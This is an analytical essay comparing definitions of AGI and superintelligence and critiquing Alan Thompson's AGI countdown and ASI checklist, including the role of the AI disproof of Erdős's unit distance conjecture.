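# When Superintelligence Would Follow AGI, and Whether to Count Progress Towards It Before AGI Arrives

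## AGI, superintelligence and the distance between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that exceeds them in nearly all fields. Forecasters usually treat the two as successive milestones and ask how long ASI would take to arrive after the first AGI. Some expect it to take months, and others expect decades.

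A related but less common question is whether anything AI does before AGI can count as progress towards ASI. Alan D. Thompson, an AI consultant who publishes running scores for both milestones, answered no until May 2026, keeping his ASI score at zero while his AGI score climbed to 97%. That looks odd in a year when AI systems have proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove. Whether it is a mistake depends a good deal on how AGI and ASI are defined.

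The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" have never had very exact meanings. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Gubrud's definition did not separate AGI from superintelligence, because a machine far beyond any person would still have counted as an AGI.

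### The levels of AGI

The best-known attempt to put AGI and ASI on one scale is Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It grades a system on performance (how well it does a task, compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well).

| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks | Narrow example | Name for a general system |
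|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none set | calculator software | General Non-AI |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI (ChatGPT in 2023) |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Competent AGI |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | Expert AGI |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI |
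| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | ASI |

The rating is a minimum, so a Competent AGI can be superhuman at some tasks and still be rated Competent. The rating does not count physical tasks. Morris and colleagues hold that a body makes a system more general, but that AGI does not need one. The rating does count learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

The percentiles compare a system with adults who already have the skill in question, so a test of English writing uses only people who are literate and fluent in English. Read literally, this means a Competent AGI has to match the median lawyer at law. That is a much higher standard than matching the median human, who knows almost no law, though people often use "Competent AGI" and "average human" interchangeably.

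Morris and colleagues decline to say which tasks belong in the test or what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably short of 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to settle claims about AGI, notes that the levels offer no single threshold and that someone still has to specify how percentiles map onto them. The framework divides generality even more coarsely, into narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) prefer a graded scale that includes success across the majority of human cognitive domains as one of its steps. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes their proposal as a critique of the binary version. The critique seems right for present purposes, because two categories leave no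 natural place for a system that beats everyone in thirty fields and fails in ten.

The levels show how widely existing uses of "AGI" differ. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGIs, a view Morris and colleagues place at Level 1. They place Legg's early definition at Level 2, and the OpenAI charter's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, at Level 4. So even people who agree about the technology can disagree about whether ASI is one level above AGI or four.

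### Other definitions of the two thresholds

Legg now distinguishes two levels of AGI below ASI. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he calls an agent a "minimal AGI" if it can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and ASI lies beyond that.

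In *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, Thompson sets AGI at the level of an average (median) human but, unlike most others, also requires it to act on the physical world through a body. Thompson asks how anything could deal with a new physical situation without one, and points out that IQ tests for children include handling blocks and toys. Thompson describes the median human of 2024 to 2026 as a 30-year-old woman from India who can make coffee in a strange kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, but cannot build a house. In *Alan’s ASI indicators (first 50)*, Thompson (2024) sets superintelligence at the level of an expert human in practically any field.

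Many later definitions of superintelligence draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites the book when it describes superintelligence as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The paper sets the lower threshold, AGI, at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains taken from the psychology of human intelligence. This definition leaves out motor skills and does not require the combined knowledge of all educated adults.

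AI Futures (2025), the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defined its thresholds for use in a computer model. An AI counts as ASI if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between it and the best humans is at least twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median professional sits at 0 on some scale of ability and the best human at 1, ASI begins at 3. The model has a separate milestone at 1, called TED-AI (for "top-human-expert-dominating"), which is an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

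In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the upper threshold higher again. They use "AGI" for roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks and equate this with Level 2 of the older scale, ignoring the difference between median humans and median skilled adults. They define an ASI as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably do better, and perhaps ten times faster.

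Genewein and colleagues freeze the humans' tools at 2010 because better tools make humans more capable, which would keep moving a threshold relative to human performance. In the extreme case, a group of people could match an ASI at anything by building one and asking it. They also consider, but decide against, a stricter test under which a system is an ASI only if adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to the result.

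*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building either "full" AGI or superintelligence, sets a high threshold for both. It defines full AGI as a system that performs roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously, at or beyond expert level. It defines superintelligence as a system that far surpasses humans in every domain and outperforms their collective expertise.

| Source | AGI | ASI | Is a body necessary? |
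|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | median human | expert human in practically any field | for AGI, yes; for ASI, unstated |
| Bostrom, as cited by Hendrycks and colleagues | no threshold cited | greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest | no |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains | Bostrom's | no |
| Morris and colleagues | median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks (Level 2) | better than every human on most cognitive tasks (Level 5) | no |
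| Legg, in The Decoder | minimal: what most people can typically do; full: everything people can do | beyond full AGI | no |
| AI Futures | nearest milestone: equal to top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | well beyond the best humans (3 on the scale above) | no |
| Genewein and colleagues | roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks | better than large organisations of experts on virtually all tasks | for AGI, no; for ASI, unstated |
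| *Keep the Future Human* | expert level or better on roughly all intellectual tasks | better than collective human expertise in all domains | no |

### Pairing one person's AGI with another's ASI

With bodies left aside, the thresholds fall in roughly this order, from lowest to highest:

1. A typical person, on most cognitive tasks. This is Legg's minimal AGI.
2. The median skilled adult, which is Competent AGI.
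3. An expert in practically any field. Here stands Thompson's ASI, and also full AGI in *Keep the Future Human*.
4. Better than every individual human, which is ASI for Morris and colleagues.
5. Far beyond the best individual, which is ASI for Bostrom and for AI Futures.
6. Better than large organisations of experts, which is ASI for Genewein and colleagues.

The order of the last two is a guess. Nobody has shown how much better than the best individual a system must be to beat ten thousand people working together, and a system that can run many copies of itself may not need to be much better.

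"The gap" is the time between the first system to reach one chosen rung and the first to reach another. The gap from rung 1 to rung 6 covers nearly everything that people argue about under the heading of superintelligence. There is no gap between full AGI in *Keep the Future Human* and ASI in Thompson's sense, because both are on rung 3. *Keep the Future Human* would class a machine on that rung as an AGI that still falls short of superintelligence, while Thompson would class it as a superintelligence. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, it would probably be an Expert AGI, two levels below ASI.

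Differences in how forecasters define AGI can affect the gap they report between AGI and ASI more than their differences of opinion about AI do. Legg expected minimal AGI in about two years and full AGI three to six years after that, according to The Decoder. Two forecasters could accept both estimates and agree on the date of ASI, yet report gaps that differ by three to six years because one counts from minimal AGI and the other from full AGI.

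A system could also qualify as ASI under one person's definition before it qualifies as AGI under another's. Demis Hassabis sets a demanding standard for AGI, which he defines as a system with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his proposed "Einstein Test", in which a system that had learned only what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Very few experts in any field could do something comparable. A machine might therefore reach expert level in practically every field, and so count as an ASI by Thompson's definition, while still failing Hassabis's test for AGI.

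Thompson's *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* contains a milder case. Besides the median-human wording, it describes AGI as understanding the world at least as well as any human in practically every field, with a body, and then, in a short version, as being at least as good as a human in every aspect. Taken at face value, "any human, in practically every field" is at least as hard to meet as "an expert human in practically any field", so a reader who relied on that wording would conclude that AGI comes last. But the list of abilities Thompson checks follows the median-human wording, so that is presumably the definition to use.

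### Nested thresholds

Reversals are impossible when thresholds are nested, meaning that every system that qualifies as an ASI must also qualify as an AGI. In symbols, if *A* is the set of possible systems that count as AGI and *S* the set that count as ASI, nesting means *S* ⊆ *A*. The first ASI is then also an AGI, so the date of the first AGI can't be later than the date of the first ASI:

*T*(AGI) ≤ *T*(ASI), and the gap *T*(ASI) − *T*(AGI) is zero or more.

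The time between AGI and superintelligence can be zero, if a single new system goes from below the threshold for AGI to above the threshold for superintelligence.

The two definitions are nested, so that any ASI is also an AGI, if every task that counts for AGI also counts for ASI, the standard for ASI is at least as high on each task, and ASI requires success on at least as large a share of the tasks. The levels defined by Morris and colleagues meet these conditions. Morris and colleagues don't specify the share, but if it were 95%, a system that beat every human on 95% of the tasks would also be above the median on those tasks, and so would meet the standard for Level 2.

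Burnell and colleagues describe how one might measure something similar. They would test a system on ten cognitive faculties and compare it with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. One profile they discuss is above the sample's median on all ten faculties, and another is at the 99th percentile on all ten. Any system that meets the second also meets the first. They hesitate to require a score at or above the sample's maximum, because the uncertainty in a maximum is hard to estimate. This is a problem for any definition that includes the words "better than every human", because although the threshold is clear in principle, no practical sample of people can confirm that a machine has crossed it.

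The third condition is the easiest to break by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues require success in all ten of their domains for a full AGI score, but the definition of superintelligence they take from Bostrom requires only "virtually all domains of interest". If a system far exceeded humans in nine domains but was very poor at the tenth, long-term storage of new memories, it would not be AGI, yet someone could argue that it was superintelligent. This may not happen in practice, because a system that can't retain new memories probably could not greatly exceed people at many tasks that take longer than a day.

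Three examples show what nesting does and doesn't settle.

A calculator beats every living person at long division, but nobody disputes that it is neither AGI nor ASI. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0, outside AI. Genewein and colleagues say that even AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is not ASI, because it is superhuman in only one domain. Whether a calculator's skill is a part of ASI is a separate question. Any superintelligence would have to be good at arithmetic, yet it would have been silly to raise an ASI score when pocket calculators went on sale. Superhuman performance at something therefore can't be enough by itself to earn a point. Whoever designs the score has to explain why some superhuman abilities count and others don't. Nesting doesn't help with this, because it concerns only the order in which whole systems cross whole thresholds.

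The next example is a system that proves major theorems but cannot assemble furniture. If it can only prove theorems, it belongs with AlphaFold. If it also writes, programs, plans and gives legal advice as well as a good professional, it is an AGI of Level 2 or higher under Morris and colleagues' definition, but not an AGI under Thompson's. Whether it is an ASI under Thompson's definition depends on whether "practically any field" includes joinery, nursing and other manual trades. If those trades count, the thresholds stay nested and the system has reached neither. If they don't, the system is an ASI but not yet an AGI, because Thompson requires a body for AGI but not for ASI.

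In November 2026, *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* stood at 99%. In his notes, Thompson attributed the remaining 1% to the lack of multi-step furniture assembly, although a table on the same page ticks IKEA assembly for 2026. A robot's difficulty with furniture assembly has no bearing on superintelligence unless the definition of ASI includes that task.

The final case is a system that equals every expert at that expert's own work but beats none of them, and does no better than any large organisation. Thompson would call it an ASI. In *Keep the Future Human*, it would be full AGI but not superintelligence. In the AI Futures model, it would be a TED-AI, at 1 on a scale where ASI begins at 3. Morris and colleagues would have to place it below Level 5, because it matches the best humans without outperforming them. Genewein and colleagues, who discuss almost this case, say that such a system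 would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between AGI and ASI as they use the terms, and that they do not need finer distinctions. Within each of these schemes, AGI still comes no later than ASI, but that order may not hold when a forecast based on one scheme is combined with a threshold from another.

A system between AGI and superintelligence might not stay there for long. Software that equals one expert can run as a thousand copies that share what they learn, and enough copies would be something like an organisation, though how well they would coordinate is an open question.

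### Milestones, progress indexes and probabilities

The date of a milestone is the date when some system first meets its definition. Legg has suggested that a system should have to pass a suite of tests of typical human cognitive tasks, after which teams of people with full access to the system would search for weak points for months and find none. Under this test, nobody would know that a system had reached the milestone until some months afterwards.

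A progress index is a score for how much of a milestone its designers judge AI to have reached, calculated with a formula they chose. The AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues adds up scores in ten domains, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got 0 out of 10 for long-term memory storage.

The choice of formula can greatly change a system's overall score. GPT-5's ten domain scores were 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, which add up to 57. But Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and someone who took that literally might score a system by its worst domain. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both get 0%, which would hide two years of rapid improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead too, since a system at 90% with no long-term memory would still be badly impaired, and they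 recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

The AGI Score also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics, which is judged by the standard of a well-educated adult. A later model that settles famous conjectures also gets 10. An index of progress towards AGI can therefore stay flat while AI moves a long way towards ASI, and measuring that movement requires a second index without such a ceiling.

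Thompson has a 50-item checklist, but it doesn't measure the distance to Thompson's definition of ASI. Some items, such as faster-than-light travel and the use of every planet in the solar system, are beyond any human expert, so a machine could reach expert level in practically any field with much of the list unmet. Other items record how widely people use AI, such as a billion humanoid robots in homes, and cost or law could delay or prevent that. Still others, such as the first major new mathematical proof, don't require general intelligence. The count could therefore rise well before a machine meets that definition and remain below 50 long afterwards.

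Keeping the ASI score at 0 until AGI reaches 100% is one more formula for an index. Such a formula can't be true or false the way a claim about a machine can, but it can be more or less useful, and it can mislead people who mistake the zero for a measurement.

A probability forecast judges how likely a milestone is to arrive by a date, so it must specify both. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, which does not mean that half of the work was done. Similarly, 99% on Thompson's countdown does not mean that AGI is 99% likely or that 1% of the waiting time is left. The last percent of an index can be the slowest if it covers the problems that nobody has solved.

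Probabilities can also change when AI hasn't, which should not happen with an index of capabilities. In December 2025, AI Futures pushed back its median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years. Most of the change came from a better model of how AI speeds up AI research, rather than from new evidence about AI systems.

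## A tracker that held superintelligence at zero until AGI

In his newsletter, *The Memo*, Thompson (2024) put AGI at 83% and ASI at "0/50 (no expected movement until post-AGI)" on 1 December. He prints both scores at the top of each issue. The AGI score comes from his countdown, and the ASI score counts the items on his 50-item checklist that he considers fully achieved.

The *Memo* issues of 16 January and 10 May 2026 still had both the zero and the note, although AGI stood at 97% by the May issue. On 24 May, Thompson (2026), in *The Memo*, raised the ASI score from 0/50 to 2/50. The AGI figure was unchanged, and the note no longer appeared in that issue or in those of 13 June, 16 July and 14 August.

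| Issue | AGI | ASI | Note beside the ASI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2024 | 83% | 0/50 | no expected movement until post-AGI |
| 16 January 2026 | 96% → 97% | 0/50 | the same |
| 10 May 2026 | 97% | 0/50 | the same |
| 24 May 2026 | 97% | 0/50 → 2/50 | none |
| 13 June 2026 | 97% | 2/50 | none |
| 16 July 2026 | 97% | 2/50 | none |
| 14 August 2026 | 97% → 98% | 2/50 | none |

The count seems to have stayed at two since then. When Thompson updated the checklist on his website on 14 November, its log still showed only items 4 and 5 as achieved.

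### A forecast about a score

In the note, Thompson was predicting how the checklist would progress, not asking anyone to delay building superintelligence. Asking for a delay would have been out of character. He introduced the checklist in November 2024 as a list of things he was looking forward to, and in October 2026 he urged South Australia to become "the world’s first ASI-ready jurisdiction".

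The note was more a forecast than a scoring rule, and by Thompson's own scoring the forecast was wrong. A rule that nothing counts before AGI would have kept the score at zero in May 2026 whatever any AI system had done, but Thompson credited two items as soon as he judged that AI had met them.

The forecast followed from the order of events Thompson expected. In the letter that introduced the checklist, he put AGI first, then a rapid leap through "the singularity" to ASI. In the same letter, he described ASI as surpassing the brightest and most gifted human minds, which is a higher standard than the expert-level performance in his formal definition.

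Thompson saw progress towards ASI even while his count stood at zero. In the same January 2026 issue that gave ASI as 0/50, he wrote that frontier AI systems were "filling up my ASI checklist". The newsletter counts only complete items, but he had been giving out marks for partial progress for some time.

### How the AGI percentage rises

Thompson raises the AGI figure by judgement rather than by formula. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* is a dated log of announcements, each labelled with a percentage or "INFO". The scale has three rough reference points. About 50% corresponds to AI that is helpful, honest and harmless, about 60% to a robot body controlled by a language model, and about 80% to a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot walks into an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee.

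The log lists 20% for the invention of the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017, 30% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 48% for GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, raised the figure from 76% to 81%, past the coffee anchor. An entry from that month lists a robot made by the company 1X as passing the coffee test, but a table of abilities on the same page has no tick for coffee until 2026.

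Some of the increases rest on very little evidence. Thompson told his readers at the time that the rise to 97% in January 2026 followed the news that Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics would put Gemini models into Atlas robots. The robots had not yet done anything new as a result of the partnership.

By the autumn of 2026, almost all of the countdown's remaining requirements involved robots. Thompson raised the countdown to 99% in September for Helix 2.5, Figure's software for humanoid robots. A robot using it tidied rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes it had never seen, succeeding 56% of the time under all-or-nothing grading. The last percentage point was for assembling furniture as reliably as an average person.

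Understanding the instructions was no longer the main difficulty. According to Thompson, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80% on a test by the research group Epoch AI that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, some with deliberate mistakes for the model to find. He contrasts this with robots' 10% success rate at inserting parts to within a millimetre, as dowels and cam locks require. In November, a new Gemini robotics model raised the success rate for packing pastries with tongs from 5% to 100%. The countdown did not change, because packing pastries involves no fasteners.

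Thompson counts abilities demonstrated "across systems", so the countdown could reach 100% when one robot can make beds and another can build a wardrobe, even if neither can do the other's job. This fits poorly with his definition of AGI, which is about a single machine.

The page also shows the risk of using an index to predict dates. In 2023, readers fitted curves to the percentages, in two cases with GPT-4's help, and got dates for AGI of January 2025, July 2025, July 2026 and October 2026, all of which have passed.

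### The fifty items

The ASI checklist has 50 one-line items in three phases, and most describe events in the world rather than abilities of a machine.

| Phase | Items | Examples | Achieved by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early ASI, discovery and simulation | 1–21 | code that recursively improves itself; a new element in the periodic table; 100 million fully autonomous surgeries | 2 |
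| Governance and economic transformation | 22–32 | an AI-run company worth $1 billion; a country with universal basic income; no more crime | 0 |
| Physical world integration | 33–50 | a million autonomous humanoids at work; a ban on human driving; faster-than-light travel | 0 |

Each item is marked as not achieved, partially achieved (orange) or achieved (green). The threshold for orange is low. Thompson explained in August 2026 that it denotes "documented material progress", which includes funded programmes, research infrastructure and other enabling work. He warns that orange does not mean an item is nearly complete.

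Some entries in the log are only loosely related to the items they count towards. In November 2025, the US president signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to use federal scientific data to train AI for research. Thompson logged it as progress on 20 items, including colonising another planet and terraforming one. A South Korean official's proposal for a "national dividend" counts towards universal basic income, and China's decision to give hospitals a standard fee for implanting brain–computer interfaces counts towards a million people using them. Thompson also logged his own submission to the South Australian inquiry against three items, though he labelled it as information only.

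About three dozen of the 50 items have at least one orange mark. If an orange mark earned an item half a point, the November score would be around 20/50 instead of 2/50. That score would be hard to take seriously, since part of it would come from counting an executive order as progress towards terraforming. But 2/50 isn't neutral either, because it gives no credit for anything short of completion.

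Thompson corrects the log when he finds a mistake. In November 2026 he credited AI agents with finding an unrecorded Maya site in Mexico, then withdrew the entry when he learned that archaeologists had mapped the site the year before.

### The result that moved the count

Items 4 and 5 are the "first major new mathematical proof" and the "first major mathematical conjecture resolved". Thompson marked both as achieved based on one result, the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Reletter's directory page for the newsletter, *The Memo by LifeArchitect.ai*, lists a special edition about the two items, dated 20 May 2026, the day OpenAI announced the result.

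In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid does a little better, with about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs for some positive constant *c*. He also showed that no arrangement can have more than a constant multiple of *n*^(3/2) pairs, because two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two places, so no two points can share three neighbours at distance 1.

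The grid's exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, because log log *n* increases without limit. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so none could keep the exponent a fixed amount above 1 for arbitrarily large *n*.

OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For some fixed *ε* > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + *ε*) unit distances. Will Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) then found a value for *ε*, which Thompson gives as 0.014. The improvement is tiny in practical terms, since a billion raised to the power 0.014 is only about 1.34. But the grid's advantage over a simple row grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*, so for large enough sets the new construction has more unit distances than the grid.

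The proof treats points in the plane as complex numbers, so two points are a unit apart when their difference has size 1. It needs many complex numbers of size 1 with a shared bound on their denominators. Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, describe how these numbers come from number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions with solutions of polynomial equations. The construction yields fewer unit distances as a quantity called the field's root discriminant increases, so the proof uses an infinite sequence of larger and larger fields in which that quantity stays bounded. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 that such sequences exist, in a part of number theory that has no obvious connection with points in the plane.

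Alon and colleagues checked the argument and wrote a shorter version, so the result does not depend on OpenAI's or Thompson's word. Two of them also praised the result publicly. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, calling it "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt described it as the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. OpenAI chose which mathematicians saw the work early and published their reactions, so there is reason for some caution about the praise, though not about the theorem.

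This result had as strong a claim to the word "major" as any AI result up to that point. But the move from 0/50 to 2/50 records only one event. Resolving a major conjecture also means producing a major proof, so item 5 could never have turned green without item 4.

The choice of result is also odd. Thompson had stopped tracking AI solutions to Erdős problems on the checklist in January 2026 because AI systems kept solving them, yet four months later a solution to one raised the count. Presumably it counted because the problem was among the best known of the many Erdős posed. Thompson had given only orange marks to earlier results, such as a solution to Erdős problem 728 that the mathematician Terence Tao considered more or less autonomous. The checklist has no written test for "major", and someone else could reasonably have started the count in 2025 or waited longer.

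### What the count can and can't register

Thompson stopped tracking mathematics in the same month that mathematics moved the count. He later explained that he considers it "a solved problem". The same issue reported a new AI result on the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in the subject, and the ASI score was still 2/50.

Dropping mathematics made no difference to the score. Both mathematical items begin with the word "first", so each could be met only once, and no further progress in mathematics between June and November 2026, however large, could have added a point.

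Outside mathematics, it is hard to tell what would turn an item green. Item 6 is the "first new discovery (i.e. a new theoretical concept)". By November, Thompson had listed dozens of results under it, including calculations in particle physics and a new enzyme system, but it was still orange. Item 2, code that recursively improves itself, was also orange, even though he had logged OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rewriting the software it runs on, which cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. He may have good reasons for leaving both items orange, since an AI that speeds up its own software has not necessarily started a self-sustaining process, and an enzyme is not a theoretical concept. But he seems to have interpreted "major" in item 5 much more generously than "new" in item 6.

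Cost or law could hold up many of the other items, whatever AI can do. Thompson more or less concedes this in the letter introducing the list, where he says "technology won’t be the limiting factor". If so, most of the count measures how quickly governments, companies and the public act on what AI can do. Some items might also come about with little help from AI, such as a universal basic income, which a parliament can legislate for on its own.

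The original forecast is easier to understand if the checklist consists of things that superintelligence would bring about, because it is then reasonable to expect almost none of them before AGI. The two exceptions needed no permission or factories, only a model to find a proof and mathematicians to check it.

Thompson had a principle for excluding narrow achievements. Beside a 2022 entry about AI-designed circuits in Nvidia's chips, he notes that this is "Narrow Superintelligence only" and that genuine ASI must be general. The unit distance result meets this standard in one sense, because he describes the model behind it as general-purpose. But the principle applies to the system rather than the achievement, and a general-purpose model can be superhuman at proofs and ordinary at much else. The checklist can't distinguish that from superhuman ability in every area.

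Another test for superintelligence on the same website gives a different result. Thompson says a model is likely to be an ASI system if it scores above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, and above 90% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 became the first to do both in February 2026, with 53.1% and 91.3%. Thompson calls it a likely "early ASI model", though he notes that it can't keep learning after training. He also describes two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, as early ASI systems, without noting that limitation.

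Thompson's measures were therefore inconsistent in February 2026. A model had already passed his test for early ASI, although he put AGI at 97% and his ASI checklist had no completed items.

Thompson's exam test sets a pass mark of 90% on GPQA, but he puts the ceiling for meaningful scores at 80%, apparently because some of the official answers are disputed. If that ceiling is right, a model can pass only by agreeing with the answer key on questions where the key may be wrong. Even on hard questions, a high exam score is also weak evidence of expert performance in "practically any field", because most expert work doesn't consist of answering questions with short answers that can be marked.

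Thompson's requirement that AGI have a body does not seem to explain the whole mismatch. Judging by his log, even a countdown for software alone would probably have been a little short of 100% when the ASI count moved. In May 2026, average people still did better than the best models on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning with trick questions, and continual learning was unfinished. Claude Fable 5.1 passed the human average on SimpleBench in September, scoring 86.6% against 83.7% for a group of nine people. Thompson did not consider the standard for truthfulness met until October.

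The forecast would be correct under a lower threshold for AGI. Thompson records that Mark Gubrud, who used the term in 1997, declared in March 2026 that AI had achieved AGI. If Gubrud is right, the ASI count stayed at zero until about two months after AGI, consistent with the note's forecast.

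## Reasons to hold superintelligence at zero, and the objections

Thompson's five-word note contained no argument. There are at least four possible reasons for a zero, though Thompson may not hold all of them. They concern the definition of ASI, what would cause it, what counts as evidence for it, and good scoring practice. They also support a rule that nothing counts as progress towards ASI before AGI arrives, which is a stronger claim than his forecast.

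Arguments about AI often leave premises out. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down 1,943 conclusions that guests reached on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that 76% of them depended on at least one premise the speaker had not stated. Speakers left out about 40% of the definitions they relied on, but only 9% of the facts. The case for holding superintelligence at zero depends heavily on definitions, so it helps to write its premises down.

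### The definition of superintelligence

The simplest reason goes like this:

1. Every ASI must also be an AGI.
2. No AGI exists yet.
3. So no ASI exists yet.
4. So progress towards ASI is zero.

Line 3 follows from the first two lines, but line 1 is true only if the thresholds are nested, and Thompson's may not be. Line 4 doesn't follow. A runner who hasn't reached the halfway mark of a marathon can't have finished it, but has still covered some of the distance.

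Holding superintelligence at zero is harder to defend if ASI requires everything that AGI requires and more, because every step towards AGI is then also a step towards ASI. Suppose AGI has 100 requirements, and ASI has the same 100 plus 100 harder ones. A system that meets 97 of the AGI requirements already meets at least 97 of the 200 for ASI, or 48.5%.

A defender of the zero can reply that an ASI score doesn't have to count the progress ASI shares with AGI. The index could start at AGI, just as climbers sometimes measure their height from base camp instead of sea level. This is a sensible way to build an index, and it explains how someone could report 97% for AGI and zero for ASI without contradiction.

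But holding superintelligence at zero until AGI works well only if AI completes every part of AGI before it goes beyond AGI in any of them. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough. An index that started at AGI would then jump from zero to a substantial figure, and much of the jump would reflect progress that AI had made years earlier.

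There is no natural zero at AGI in the theory of machine intelligence either. Genewein and colleagues describe intelligence as a continuum, and they base this on a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. The Legg–Hutter score of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over every computable environment *μ*, *V* is the reward the agent can expect to earn there, and *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. Nobody can compute this score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide to intuition. But under this measure, a system that does well at some tasks and badly at others scores above zero. A median human has a score too, and nothing special happens to the scale at that point.

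### What would cause superintelligence

The causal reason is probably the closest to what Thompson had in mind when he predicted a rapid leap after AGI.

1. AI will do the research that produces ASI, because people can't do it, or can't do it quickly.
2. Only an AGI can do that research.
3. So the process that leads to ASI starts when AGI arrives, and there is nothing to record before then.

The second premise is the weak one. AI research requires writing programs, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but not assembling a wardrobe, which was roughly the only ability still missing from Thompson's countdown in November 2026.

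AGI in Thompson's sense might not be sufficient to start the process, either. The median human can't do AI research, so a machine that performed at the median human's level at everything might not be able to do it. The premise seems more plausible under the Competent AGI standard, since a system that matches the median skilled adult at every skill would match the median AI researcher at AI research. But that standard also includes many skills that no AI researcher uses, so meeting it might still be unnecessary.

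Systems that fall short of AGI already do some of the work of improving AI. Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that AI is already helping to produce better training data for its successors. In November 2026, Thompson logged an experiment in which MIT researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to make a small language model better at mathematics by editing its weights, the numbers normally set by training. Astra changed 0.016% of them, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The small model has under a billion weights, so this is a long way from an AI redesigning itself, but it is still AI research, and Astra did it while the countdown to AGI stood at 99%.

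The best reply in defence of zero is that partial automation may not speed research up much. If AI did half of the steps in a project instantly, and people took as long as before over the other half, the project would go only twice as fast. Most of the acceleration would come only once AI could do nearly everything. This seems right, but it is a reason to expect most of the progress to come late, not to count the progress before AGI as zero.

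Anyone who accepts the causal reason should also want a different index, one that tracks how much of AI research AI does. Such an index would start to move well before AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, calls how much AI is speeding up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. It says people with long timelines should reconsider if, for example, AI completes software projects of several weeks without help or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Genewein and colleagues also recommend tracking the automation of research, as a modest measure that could greatly improve forecasts.

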